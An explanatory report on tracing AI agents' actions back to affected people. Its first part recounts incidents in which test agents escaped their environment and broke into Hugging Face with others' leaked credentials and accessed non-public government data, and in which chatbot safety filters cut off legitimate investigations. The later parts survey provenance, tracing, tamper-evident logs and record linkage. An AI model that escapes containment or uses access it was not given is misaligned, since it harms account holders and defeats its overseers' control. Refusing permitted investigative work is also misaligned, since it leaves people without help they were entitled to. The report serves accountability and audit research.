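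There were other cases besides the Medicare portal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents of this kind. It was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 specialised chips. No affected person and few agencies could run such a search.

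OpenAI also decided which incidents to report. Smalley and Greig write that OpenAI considered the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare too minor for its disclosure criterion, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". The tabled chronology describes a failed attempt there to get non-public data. Both descriptions can be true if the agent ended up with only public files, but the institute would need its own logs or OpenAI's to confirm this. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none, which outsiders also have to take on trust.

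### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test got out of their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Unlike Services Australia, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It cut off access on 13 July and went public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The company had not finished checking whether any partner or customer data was affected.

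Hugging Face had an unusually detailed record of what the agents did on its systems. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know which model was behind them. It used AI for much of the analysis. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the leading models' safety guardrails blocked some of this work, so the company used GLM instead, a Chinese model with downloadable weights.

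Shambaugh had run into a similar obstacle. When he asked chatbots to research his case, their safety filters often ended the conversation. Readers suggested that the filters were reacting to text people had posted on the agent's pages to trigger a refusal. Whatever the cause, someone without Hugging Face's staff or Shambaugh's skills may be unable to get help from chatbots, the most accessible tool for an investigation.

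OpenAI had the other half of the evidence but did not know it. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

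In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account at another company and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI system. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that their investigations probably concerned the same incident, and it announced its involvement the next day.

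This was record linkage, applied to incidents instead of people. It worked because the shared details were specific. Many people may share Ana's name, but two unrelated investigations are very unlikely to turn up the same two credentials and the same outside account by chance. The connection emerged only because OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face about the credentials. The companies had been in touch about the break-in three days earlier without linking the incidents.

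### Whose accounts were involved?

Some of the people affected by the incident were account holders, though most coverage treated it as a matter between two companies. The agents used credentials that belonged to users of Hugging Face and other services and were already exposed on the internet. In its report, OpenAI singles out one account that the agents used from 9 to 13 July, at a firm it calls only Organization 1. OpenAI found no evidence that they affected the firm's data or systems beyond using the account. The agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

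These account holders did not run the agents or take part in the test, but a service's logs would normally record the agents' actions under the account holder's name. An investigator with only those logs might suspect the account holder. Because the report does not name Organization 1, the account's owner could not tell from it that the account was theirs. Hugging Face said it would contact affected parties directly "as required".

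In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach describes how both companies later revised their public accounts of the incident. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that some other reported incidents were separate. Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure as long as each correction is dated, because readers can then see what the organisation knew and when. Dubach also notes that, in the final record, Hugging Face's first recovered action dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the daily totals add up to 17,613 actions.

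This is probably the best-verified of the three reconstructions. Two organisations found that their separate records matched, and each brought in outside specialists. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to assess how its models had behaved.

### The cases side by side

| | MJ Rathbun | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Shambaugh, the target | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Hugging Face |
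| Evidence on the affected side | Public GitHub activity | Any server logs that Services Australia kept | More than 17,000 recorded events |
| Evidence on the operator's side | The agent's files, with partial logs at several vendors | The agent's trace | Test records and files from an outside account |
| Time until the affected side knew the operator | The operator came forward but gave no name | 84 days from the access, when staff saw OpenAI's email | 11 days from the first recovered action |
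| What people established | When the agent acted and what it published | When it got in and, by OpenAI's account, what it read and wrote | What the agents did and whose they were |
| What outsiders still cannot settle | Whether the operator ordered the post | Whether "no evidence" means no access | Which account holders were involved |

In every case, the affected side learned who the operator was only after the operator made contact. Hugging Face came closest to identifying the operator on its own, since its evidence already contained the name of an OpenAI system. The length of the delay had little to do with how much evidence existed. OpenAI had the Medicare trace from the first day, but nobody looked at it for weeks.

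Only Shambaugh's investigation was organised around a person, and he did most of it himself. He has written that he had the time and expertise to respond the same day, and that "the next thousand people won't be ready". The official investigations were meant to explain what had happened to a website and to a company's systems. To reconstruct from either one what had happened to a particular person, somebody would have to go through the same records again and work out which people each action had affected.

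These cases are also easier than most because somebody found out about them. Ana has only a letter asking for a larger deposit, whereas Shambaugh could read a post with his name in it, Hugging Face had security staff watching its systems, and OpenAI had the resources to search billions of runs.

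## What has to be recorded while an agent runs?

Hugging Face could reconstruct more than 17,000 events because its systems had recorded them as they happened. To do the same for Ana, an investigator would need records of E1 to E6 that show what each step read, what it produced and which earlier steps it depended on. Several existing formats can record some of this information, though most are meant for scientists, software engineers or security staff.

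### Recording what each thing came from

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, is the most general format for provenance. It describes the world with three types of item. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a web page or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything with some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work. Agents in this sense include people, organisations and running software, such as an AI agent.

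Seven core relations connect these items. Usage connects an activity to the entities it reads, and generation connects it to the entities it produces. Derivation connects an entity to an earlier one that it came from. Communication connects two activities when one uses something the other produced. Association connects an activity to the agent responsible for it, and attribution does the same for an entity. Delegation connects an agent to the agent it acted for, and the delegating agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

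The first three events in Ana's case would look like this:

| Event | Activity | Entities it used | Entity it generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Search for "Ana Ruiz" | Ana's application | Search results, including the namesake's judgment |
| E1 | Update the applicant file | Search results; Ana's file, version 1 | Ana's file, version 2 |
| E2 | Write to memory | Ana's file, version 2 | The "payment risk" note |
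| E3 | Rank the applicants | The note; 40 applications | The ranking, with Ana 19th |

All four activities would be associated with the letting agency's AI agent, which acted on the agency's behalf. An investigator could follow the links up the table from the ranking to the search results, or down it from the note to each later use. PROV can also record that an activity ended an entity's existence, which covers the deletion in E6. After the clean-up, the graph would still show that the search results had existed and which step used them, but it would no longer hold their contents.

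A step can use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first. W3C's example is an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, the agent could have read the note in E3 but ranked Ana 19th for other reasons. The standard doesn't specify how to determine whether a derivation took place, so whoever records one in a PROV graph has to determine that by other means.

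The standard is older than today's language models and has no special terms for prompts or model calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, added them. Their model includes the prompt, the response, the AI model with its provider and settings, each call to that model, and each use of a tool. A tool's record links to the model calls that informed it. E2 would then become a chain of four items:

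1. a prompt that contained Ana's file
2. a model call that used the prompt
3. a response that asked to save the words "payment risk"
4. a tool use that wrote the note

With this much detail, an investigator could tell whether the model came up with the words "payment risk" or found them in the file.

Developers add a short label to the code of each tool and a wrapper around the connection to the model, and the software captures inputs and outputs automatically. Souza and colleagues demonstrated this method on a workflow that simulates a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An AI agent chooses the settings for each layer, and each choice informs the next, so one mistake can spread through the rest of the print. A user can ask where faulty data came from and which later layers it reached. An investigator would ask similar questions about Ana's note. But the live link between the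 printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the paper reports no measurements of how complete the records were.

### Passing an identifier from service to service

Records in different systems are easier to join if they contain the same identifier. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a short header, called traceparent, that software can attach to a web request. It has four parts:

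| Part | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 00 | Identifies the version of the format |
| Trace ID | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | Stays the same for the whole chain of requests |
| Parent ID | b7ad6b7169203331 | Identifies the step that sent this request |
| Flags | 01 | Shows whether the sender may have recorded its step |

Suppose that in E1 the letting agency's agent calls a search provider, which then calls a database of court records. The agent's software creates a trace ID and sends it to the search provider with a parent ID, which identifies the agent's own step. The search provider passes the same trace ID to the database but replaces the parent ID with the ID of its own step. Anyone with access to all three logs could later search for the trace ID and use the parent IDs to put the steps in order.

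OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, uses the same header, as OpenObserve explains. It calls the record of a single operation a span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* names the operations that agents perform. These names are still changing, and in April 2026 OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still had the status "Development". According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field for the AI system with one for the model's provider, and later versions added records for tool connections and document retrieval. An investigator who searched a year of logs for one field name could therefore miss some of the relevant records.

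A trace breaks when software along the way drops the header, according to Dynatrace, a monitoring company. It can also break at a service that cannot read the header's version number. W3C says such a service should start a new trace, which gives the steps before and after that service different IDs.

Many services also record only a sample of requests, because recording all of them under heavy load takes too many resources. Typical requests are enough for an engineer who wants to know why a website is slow, but Ana needs the records of her own case. If each session had one trace and the letting agency kept one trace in 100 at random, it would have the traces of both the session that wrote the note and the session that used it in only one case in 10,000.

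Even if every request were recorded, the link between E2 and E3 would probably be missing, because the header travels with requests and the note reached the second session as a saved file. Unless a developer stores the first session's trace ID with the note, an investigator would need the version history of the agent's memory to connect the two. The header also doesn't give anyone access to another company's logs. Even if the partner agency recorded the same trace ID in E4, Ana would still have to persuade both agencies to search for it.

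### When is a record good enough?

Nian and colleagues set out five dimensions of auditability, each with two measures.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | First measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Share of the necessary details kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record shows | Total length of the missing phases |
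| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle | Time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete delegation chain | Average length of the chain that the record shows |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Strength of protection, from level 0 to level 3 | Time needed to check the record |

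For the first dimension, the measures are:

Action coverage = (relevant actions with at least one recorded detail) ÷ (all relevant actions)

Record fidelity = the average, over the recorded actions, of (necessary details recorded) ÷ (necessary details)

The letting agency's agent carried out five of the six events in Ana's case, all except E5. Suppose an investigator needs four details of each action: the time, the tool, what the agent sent and what came back. If the agent's log leaves out memory writes and keeps only the time and tool of other actions, action coverage is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 and record fidelity is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. From the log, the investigator could tell that the agent ran a search one morning but not that it searched for Ana.

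Lifecycle coverage means recording phases such as retries, approvals and handoffs. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent sends an email after a check has blocked its first version and a person has approved the second. If the log shows only the final email, a reader can't tell that an earlier version was blocked or that a person approved this one. A phase may also be missing from the log because it never took place. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but they treat the problem as unsolved.

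Action coverage is similarly hard to calculate, because the denominator includes actions that nobody recorded. An investigator who has only the agency's log usually cannot calculate it, though a tester who knows everything the agent did can.

For policy checkability, Nian and colleagues consider rules that a computer can check, such as "this tool requires the user's approval first". A record can show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or leave the matter undecidable. They prove that if any detail needed to check a rule is missing from every record that could help settle it, compliance with that rule is undecidable. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the practical effect can be large. Suppose the letting agency had a rule that its agent must compare dates of birth before it attaches a court judgment to a file. If the log has no place for the result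 of that comparison, nobody can use the log to check whether the agent followed the rule for any attachment, even if the log records 10,000 attachments.

Existing logs have gaps of this kind. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed agents' traces through an automatic rule checker. The traces rarely included approvals and never timestamps. The checker could not properly apply rules about the order of events, so it mostly flagged types of action that looked risky. It caught most of the attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

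The framework requires an operator to set a minimum score for most of these measures, but Nian and colleagues give no guidance on what it should be. An average could also hide the one gap that matters to a particular person. A log with 99% action coverage would be excellent for most purposes but could still leave out E2.

### Can operators keep such records in practice?

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of results, all from tools that they built themselves.

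The first is a security scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects. It produced 617 findings, and the scanner rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept whatever the language model sends without checking it. The researchers argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure whether anyone could audit the six projects. The number of real faults is also uncertain, because only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The researchers also scanned OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, with a later version of the tool, which automatically classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Many of those reflected OpenClaw's deliberate trust in its plug-ins, so the false-alarm rate may have been lower for the six projects.

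Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the operator's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would be unlikely to notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

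These figures weaken the argument that good records would slow agents down. Shah and Kathrotia cite a system that only logs actions and adds about 0.05 milliseconds to each, so most of the delay probably comes from checking the calls. Aegis records the program that made the call and its session, but not the full delegation chain. In E4, its records could show that a sub-agent sent the note but might not show which earlier instruction led the sub-agent to send it.

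The third set of results covers what an investigator can recover when the logs are missing. The method tested hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a finished text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of text fragments correctly. In a harder test that stripped out every agent's identity, its agent-level accuracy was only about 22% to 24%, compared with 0% to 4.17% for other methods.

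This could help where several agents have contributed to a long report and someone has copied it without its history. It is less useful for Ana because the operator must build the pattern in before the agents write anything, and a two-word note is probably too short to hold one. The method also identifies only who wrote the text, so it could not show that E3 took place or what the deleted search results contained.

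Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully audited any working system. Their results show that it is practical for operators to record tool calls in detail, but not that such records would be enough to settle a real dispute.

### Making changes to a log detectable

An intruder, or an operator with something to hide, might edit a log after the event. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) describes one way to build such a log using a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters called a digest. The same text always produces the same digest, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different one.

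To add a record to the log, the software:

1. takes the whole of the previous record and writes it out in a standard form, so that every computer produces exactly the same characters;
2. calculates the digest of that text;
3. stores the digest inside the new record.

Suppose record 3 contains the "payment risk" note and somebody later changes it to "no concerns". Record 4 still contains the digest of the original, so a checker who recalculates the digest of record 3 will get a different result and know that something has changed.

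An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every later digest as well, and the chain would look intact. Digital signatures make this harder. The software calculates a digest of each new record and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an intruder without the private key could not produce valid signatures for replacement records.

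However, if the letting agency holds its own key, it could sign a new version of the whole log. To guard against this, Sharif suggests storing a digest of each session in a separate system that does not allow changes, or getting a timestamp from an outside service. If Ana's lawyer or a regulator already had the digest for session 1, they could tell if the agency had rewritten that session.

Nian and colleagues rank the protections in four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change the log unnoticed. At level 1, the system prevents people from deleting or reordering entries. Level 2 adds the chain of digests, and level 3 adds signatures. Signing an old log raises its level only from that moment on, because someone may have changed it before then.

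None of these protections can show that the log is complete. If the software never recorded the memory write in E2, record 2 would be the search, record 3 would be whatever came after the note, and every digest and signature would still be correct. A false entry would also pass the checks as long as nobody changed it afterwards. In Sharif's design, each session has its own chain, so the agency could delete session 2 entirely, including the ranking in E3, and the chains for sessions 1 and 3 would still pass. An outside copy of the session digests, or a mention of session 2 in another log, might reveal the deletion.

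Sharif acknowledges that an agent that writes its own log could leave things out. For the more trusted levels of operation, he therefore recommends a separate recording program, which he describes as having no incentive to omit anything. The program has no such incentive, but the company that runs it might. The letting agency, for example, could configure a separate recorder to ignore memory writes. Stronger evidence would come from a party with different interests, such as the search provider, whose log might show a request missing from the agency's.

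If an agent records an action only after taking it, a crash in between can leave the action unrecorded. A record written afterwards also cannot prove that anyone checked the action first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif would require one record before any action that changes something outside the agent and another of the result.

### What three designs for audit trails cover

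*Agent Audit Trail* aims to give every agent the same log format, partly to meet the record-keeping requirement in the EU AI Act. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it and lists the first version as an individual submission. The second version, from August 2026, expires in February 2027.

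The draft has entries for tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations, requests for human help, errors, and events such as the start of a session. To protect privacy, it prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log, which stores digests of them instead. E1 would appear as a call to a search tool, with a time and a 64-character string. Nobody can recover Ana's name or the judgment from that string, which can only confirm that a copy kept somewhere else is unchanged. If E6 deleted the last copy of the search results, the log could help prove that they had existed but could not show that they concerned a different Ana Ruiz.

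Nian and colleagues describe a design by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) that chains together records of how a company trains, adjusts, deploys and monitors a language model. Each record identifies who acted. The design could show who approved the model that the letting agency used and when a new version replaced it, which would help if many applicants had trouble after an update. It has no entries for tool calls or handoffs between agents, so none of the events in Ana's table would appear.

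Shah and Kathrotia, two researchers at Google, concentrate on what happens between tool calls. In a long run, the harness moves information between the model's context, the session history, the agent's memory and the outside world. They identify eight kinds of transfer and argue that ordinary traces miss much of what changes along the way. Three of them are especially relevant to a case like Ana's:

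- **Summarising old context.** When the context gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. In one benchmark that they cite, summaries kept on average only 17% of the restrictions that users had set. An agent could forget an instruction such as "do not use court records" and leave no sign of it in a list of tool calls.
- **Merging memories.** An agent may keep a claim but lose the information about how far to trust it. In another study that they cite, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The note in E2 has the same fault, because it keeps the conclusion and drops the uncertain match behind it. In that study, a label recording each memory's authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.
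- **Undoing a failed attempt.** The harness may remove text from the conversation while the server that runs the model still holds a processed copy of it. In a third study, such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. If the letting agency removed the judgment and continued the same session, the judgment could in principle still affect the result, and the log of the new request would not contain it.

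The proposed record has the same fields for every kind of transfer: the time, the session, the component that acted, the approval it relied on, the sources of the information that went in and out, and any checks. Each record averages about 524 bytes, so 1,000 transfers take up roughly half a megabyte. The full text is stored separately and would need far more space.

Shah and Kathrotia tested this on 240 artificial runs, half of which contained one of six kinds of fault.

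| Type of record | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Full records without information about sources | Not reported | Not reported | 48.3% |

The gap is large partly because the test was designed around faults during transfers, and it compared the paper's own records with records that have no fields for them. Real agents will probably fail in ways nobody planned for, so the 98.3% figure should not be expected to carry over. The last row is more informative because it compares two versions of the same design. The success rate fell by half without information about where each item came from, which suggests that a record of sources is especially valuable for tracing an error back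 to its start.

The design also assumes that nobody has tampered with the harness and that the operator cannot rewrite the log. These assumptions are reasonable for a company looking for its own faults, but Ana would have less reason to accept them. Shah and Kathrotia also leave open the problem of actions an agent takes through a route the harness does not log.

### Whom did the action affect?

All these formats can help an investigator find out what an agent did, and some can show who was responsible. Ana's question is which actions affected her. The people and systems that each format identifies are as follows:

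| Format | Whom or what it identifies |
|---|---|
| W3C's PROV | People, organisations and software with some responsibility |
| Souza and colleagues' extension of PROV | The AI agent, its model, and the person or organisation behind the work |
| W3C's trace header | The chain of requests and the step that sent each one |
| OpenTelemetry fields described by Honeycomb and TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* | The conversation, the agent, its version and the type of operation |
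| Nian and colleagues' model of a run | The delegation chain back to whoever started it |
| Sharif's draft | The agent, the session, the recording program and any human who overrode the agent |
| Shah and Kathrotia's record | The component that acted and the person or organisation responsible |

The table has no field for a person affected by an action. PROV has a type for people, but it is a kind of agent, which means someone who bears responsibility, and Ana bears none for the ranking. The IETF draft comes close with an optional field for the result of a sanctions check, but it stores only whether there was a match, not whom the agent checked. TinyFish makes a similar criticism of OpenTelemetry from an auditor's point of view, that its agent fields identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act.

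The result about missing details applies here too, because if no record contains Ana's identity or anything that leads to it, nobody can use the log to decide which of the agent's actions affected Ana. Records often do contain something, such as an applicant number in a file name or a name in the text of a search. An investigator would then have to search every record for every form that Ana's identity might take. This search would fail on a log that follows the IETF draft, because the log contains only digests. Yet the draft also requires organisations to work out which records contain personal data, so that they can respond to deletion requests. To do that, they would need a separate index of people, which the draft does not specify.

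An operator could add the missing field today. PROV allows extra attributes, and Sharif's draft calls for other software to preserve unfamiliar details in a record. Deciding what to put in the field is harder. The ranking in E3 affected Ana and also the 16 applicants who each moved up one place. When the agent wrote the note in E2, nobody could have known that another agency would later use it to set a deposit. A field that the software fills in when it writes the record can therefore cover only the effects that are already apparent. Later effects have to be traced through the links between records.

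Having the harness fill in the field is also safer than leaving it to the agent. In E1, the agent believed that the judgment was Ana's. If it had recorded whose information it was using, it would have written "Ana Ruiz" and meant the wrong person. The harness could instead copy the identifier of the file that the agent changed, such as an applicant number, and record the judgment's court reference separately. The log would then show that an action had changed Ana's file, without repeating the agent's assumption about whose debt it was. An applicant number is also less revealing than a name, which matters because a list of the people affected by every action would itself be sensitive. But the partner agency would have its own number for Ana, and someone would still have to establish that the two numbers belong to the same person.

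## How are scattered records joined to one person?

The letting agency knows Ana as applicant 7, and the partner agency writes to her by email. Companies usually arrange their agents' logs by run, customer account or tool, because that suits the staff who look for faults or check bills. To collect the records that concern Ana, an investigator needs a second index that links each person to the records of actions that affected them.

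### Building an index of people

To build the index, software first tags each action with the people it concerns, usually through an identifier such as an applicant number. An investigator then works out which names, numbers and addresses belong to the same person. Finally, the investigator traces information from that person's records into the notes, files and messages the agent made from it, which may contain no identifier.

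In Ana's case, the two agencies' logs might look like this:

| Event | What the log contains | What connects it to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | A search for "Ana Ruiz" and a change to applicant 7's file | Her name and applicant number |
| E2 | A new memory file, 7.txt, containing "payment risk" | The number in the file name |
| E3 | A read of 7.txt and a new ranking of 40 applicant numbers | The number, and the use of the note |
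| E4 | A message to the partner agency with an email address and the note | Her email address |
| E5 | An email demanding a double deposit | Her email address |
| E6 | The deletion of a file of search results | The file came from the search in E1 |

A search for Ana's name and email address would find E1, E4 and E5. The records of E2 and E3 contain only the number 7, and the agency has an applicant 7 for every flat it lets, so the investigator would also need the list of applicants for the flat Ana applied for. To link E6 to Ana, the investigator would need a record, such as a PROV graph, showing that the deleted file came from the search in E1.

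A company may also split one person into two by accident. Suppose the letting agency's policy is one applicant number per person, but its software issues a new one whenever an applicant edits the form. If Ana corrected her phone number, her history would be split between two applicant numbers, even though every record was accurate and none was missing. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026), a formal study of such mismatches, compares how a policy groups records with how the software groups them. A single pair of records that the policy assigns to one person and the software assigns to two proves a mismatch. Case also proves that a system can pass this check and later fail it with no change to the software or the records, because new information can show that two old records concern the same person.

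### Deciding whether two records match

The standard method for matching imperfect records comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free software package for record linkage, explains it using three probabilities:

- λ is the chance that two records belong to the same person, before anyone compares them.
- *m* is the chance of a particular result, such as identical surnames, if they do belong to the same person.
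- *u* is the chance of that result if they belong to different people.

The value of *m* mostly depends on how accurate the data is, and *u* on how often people share a detail by coincidence. Each comparison gets a weight of log₂(*m* ÷ *u*), so every extra point doubles the odds of a match. The total is:

W = log₂(λ ÷ (1 − λ)) + the sum of the weights

The probability of a match is then 2ᵂ ÷ (1 + 2ᵂ).

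Suppose an agent compares Ana's application with a court judgment, and one in a million such pairs is a true match. The figures below are invented, except those for dates of birth, which follow Splink's examples.

| Comparison | *m* | *u* | Weight | Running total | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before comparing | | | | −19.9 | 0.0001% |
| Same full name | 0.95 | 0.00001 | +16.5 | −3.4 | 9% |
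| Same city | 0.9 | 0.05 | +4.2 | +0.8 | 63% |
| Different dates of birth | 0.02 | 0.9999 | −5.6 | −4.9 | 3% |

Based on the name alone, there is a 9% chance that the judgment is Ana's. One person in 100,000 shares her name, so a database of a million judgments would contain about ten against other people called Ana Ruiz. The agent in E1 attached the judgment on roughly this evidence. If the dates of birth had also matched, the probability would have been above 99.9%.

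Fellegi and Sunter's rule sorts pairs into links, nonlinks and possible links, which are left for a later decision, usually by a person. A 63% match is a natural one for a person to check. Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, explains that no other rule with the same limits on error rates leaves fewer possible links. This holds only if the probabilities are known, and in practice people have to estimate them. Adding up the weights also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If Ruiz is a common surname in a city, the total overstates the evidence from two records sharing that surname and city.

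### Why most links can be wrong

Even an accurate matcher can produce mostly false links when few of the records concern the person. Suppose the letting agency's log contains 1,000,000 events and 200 of them concern Ana. A matcher that finds 95% of those 200 and wrongly links 0.1% of the rest to her would produce 190 correct links and about 1,000 false ones.

| | Events that concern Ana | Other events | Total |
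|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 200 | 999,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Linked to Ana | 190 | about 1,000 | about 1,190 |

The matcher finds 95% of Ana's events (its recall), but only 190 of its roughly 1,190 links are correct, a precision of 16%.

Every false link repeats the error in E1 by putting somebody else's event in Ana's history. The false links are also unlikely to be random. If Ana's namesake once rented through the same agency, the namesake's late payments would be among the events most likely to end up in Ana's history, and an investigator who saw them might conclude that the "payment risk" note was fair.

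Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a general formula for precision:

Precision = πT ÷ (πT + πX + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of items that have a true match. Of those items, the matcher links a share T to the right person and a share X to the wrong one. F is the share of the remaining items that it links to anyone. With π = 0.0002, T = 0.95, X = 0 and F = 0.001, the formula gives the same 16%.

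To reach 90% precision without missing more events, the matcher would have to cut its false-match rate from 0.1% to about 0.002%. Searching fewer records is usually easier. If all 200 of Ana's events were in sessions that dealt with one building, and those sessions contained 10,000 events, the original matcher would make about 10 false links and its precision would be 95%. But a narrow search misses anything that happened elsewhere, such as another team's agent reading the note.

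### How well do language models match records?

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested matching on records of people, companies and other entities from sanctions lists and similar sources. Analysts had decided whether the records matched in about two-thirds of the 755,540 pairs, and the rest were automatic matches that followed from those decisions. In one pair, which closely resembles E1, two people on a Pakistani list have the same name and country but different identity numbers and fathers' names. A rule-based matcher scored them 0.98 out of 1 as the same person.

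In tests on samples of these pairs, the rule-based matcher matched about 62% of the pairs that should not have been matched. GPT-4o, the best language model overall, wrongly matched about 4%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly matched about 3% but missed about 8% of the true matches.

These error rates are for difficult pairs, because a filter had already removed pairs with little in common. The rates across a whole log would be much lower. But precision is higher in this test than it would be in a log, because 77% of the test pairs were true matches. GPT-4o's precision was 98.8%, but with the same error rates it would be about 20% if only 1 pair in 100 matched.

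Matching also depends on the instructions given to the models. The default prompt told them to look for conflicts, treat missing details as normal and answer "same" unless they found an explicit conflict. That is reasonable when most pairs match, but it would be dangerous in E1. A judgment with no date of birth doesn't conflict with anything in Ana's file, so a model that followed this prompt would attach the judgment to her file.

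Language models help most when records are messy. Dasanaike (2026) designed *EnsembleLink* to work without labelled examples. It runs on a local computer, so an agency could use it without sending its logs to another company. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares EnsembleLink with Splink using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number out of 100.

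| Records | EnsembleLink | Splink |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina voters with changed addresses | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| The same, with 20% unmatched | 96.1 | 95.3 |
| Hard variants of pairs from five domains | 83.2 | 66.3 |

The choice of method barely matters on the voter records. But even the harder voter test has far more true matches than an agent's log, because almost every event in the log concerns somebody else.

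Names often make records hard to match. In *Structure-Guided Entity Resolution*, Chourasia, Kapoor and Patil (2026) used Indian identity data, where naming customs vary, people transliterate the same name in different ways, and typing errors are frequent. They trained a language model to recognise the parts of a name before training it to decide whether two names matched. An investigator without such a tool could miss some of a person's records while merging records that belong to different people.

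### Following information with labels

Matching can find records that contain a clue to Ana's identity. To trace what an agent did with her information afterwards, an investigator can use data-flow labels, which security engineers developed to track sensitive or untrustworthy data. Software labels a piece of data at its source and copies the label to anything made from it. Engineers call this taint tracking when the labels mark data that may be unsafe.

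*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that labels an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results by how secret and how trustworthy they are. Before the agent takes an important action, FIDES checks the labels against the operator's rules. With suitable rules, it stopped every attack in a standard test where hidden instructions are used to hijack an agent. The test measured how well FIDES blocks attacks, not how well it helps reconstruct an agent's actions, but a similar system could use labels that identify people.

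Suppose every item from Ana's file were labeled "applicant 7" and the court judgment were labeled with its own reference number. The note in E2, the ranking in E3 and the message in E4 would inherit both labels, and so would the deposit demand if the partner agency kept them. An investigator could then find the ranking even though it does not contain Ana's name, and could list everything that used the judgment.

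The labels have to last as long as the information does. In *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, stored items keep their labels when later requests retrieve them. An action also inherits the labels of any data that determined whether it would happen. If the agent invited only applicants without a risk note to a viewing, the invitations would inherit the notes' labels even though they contained none of the notes' text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as its content.

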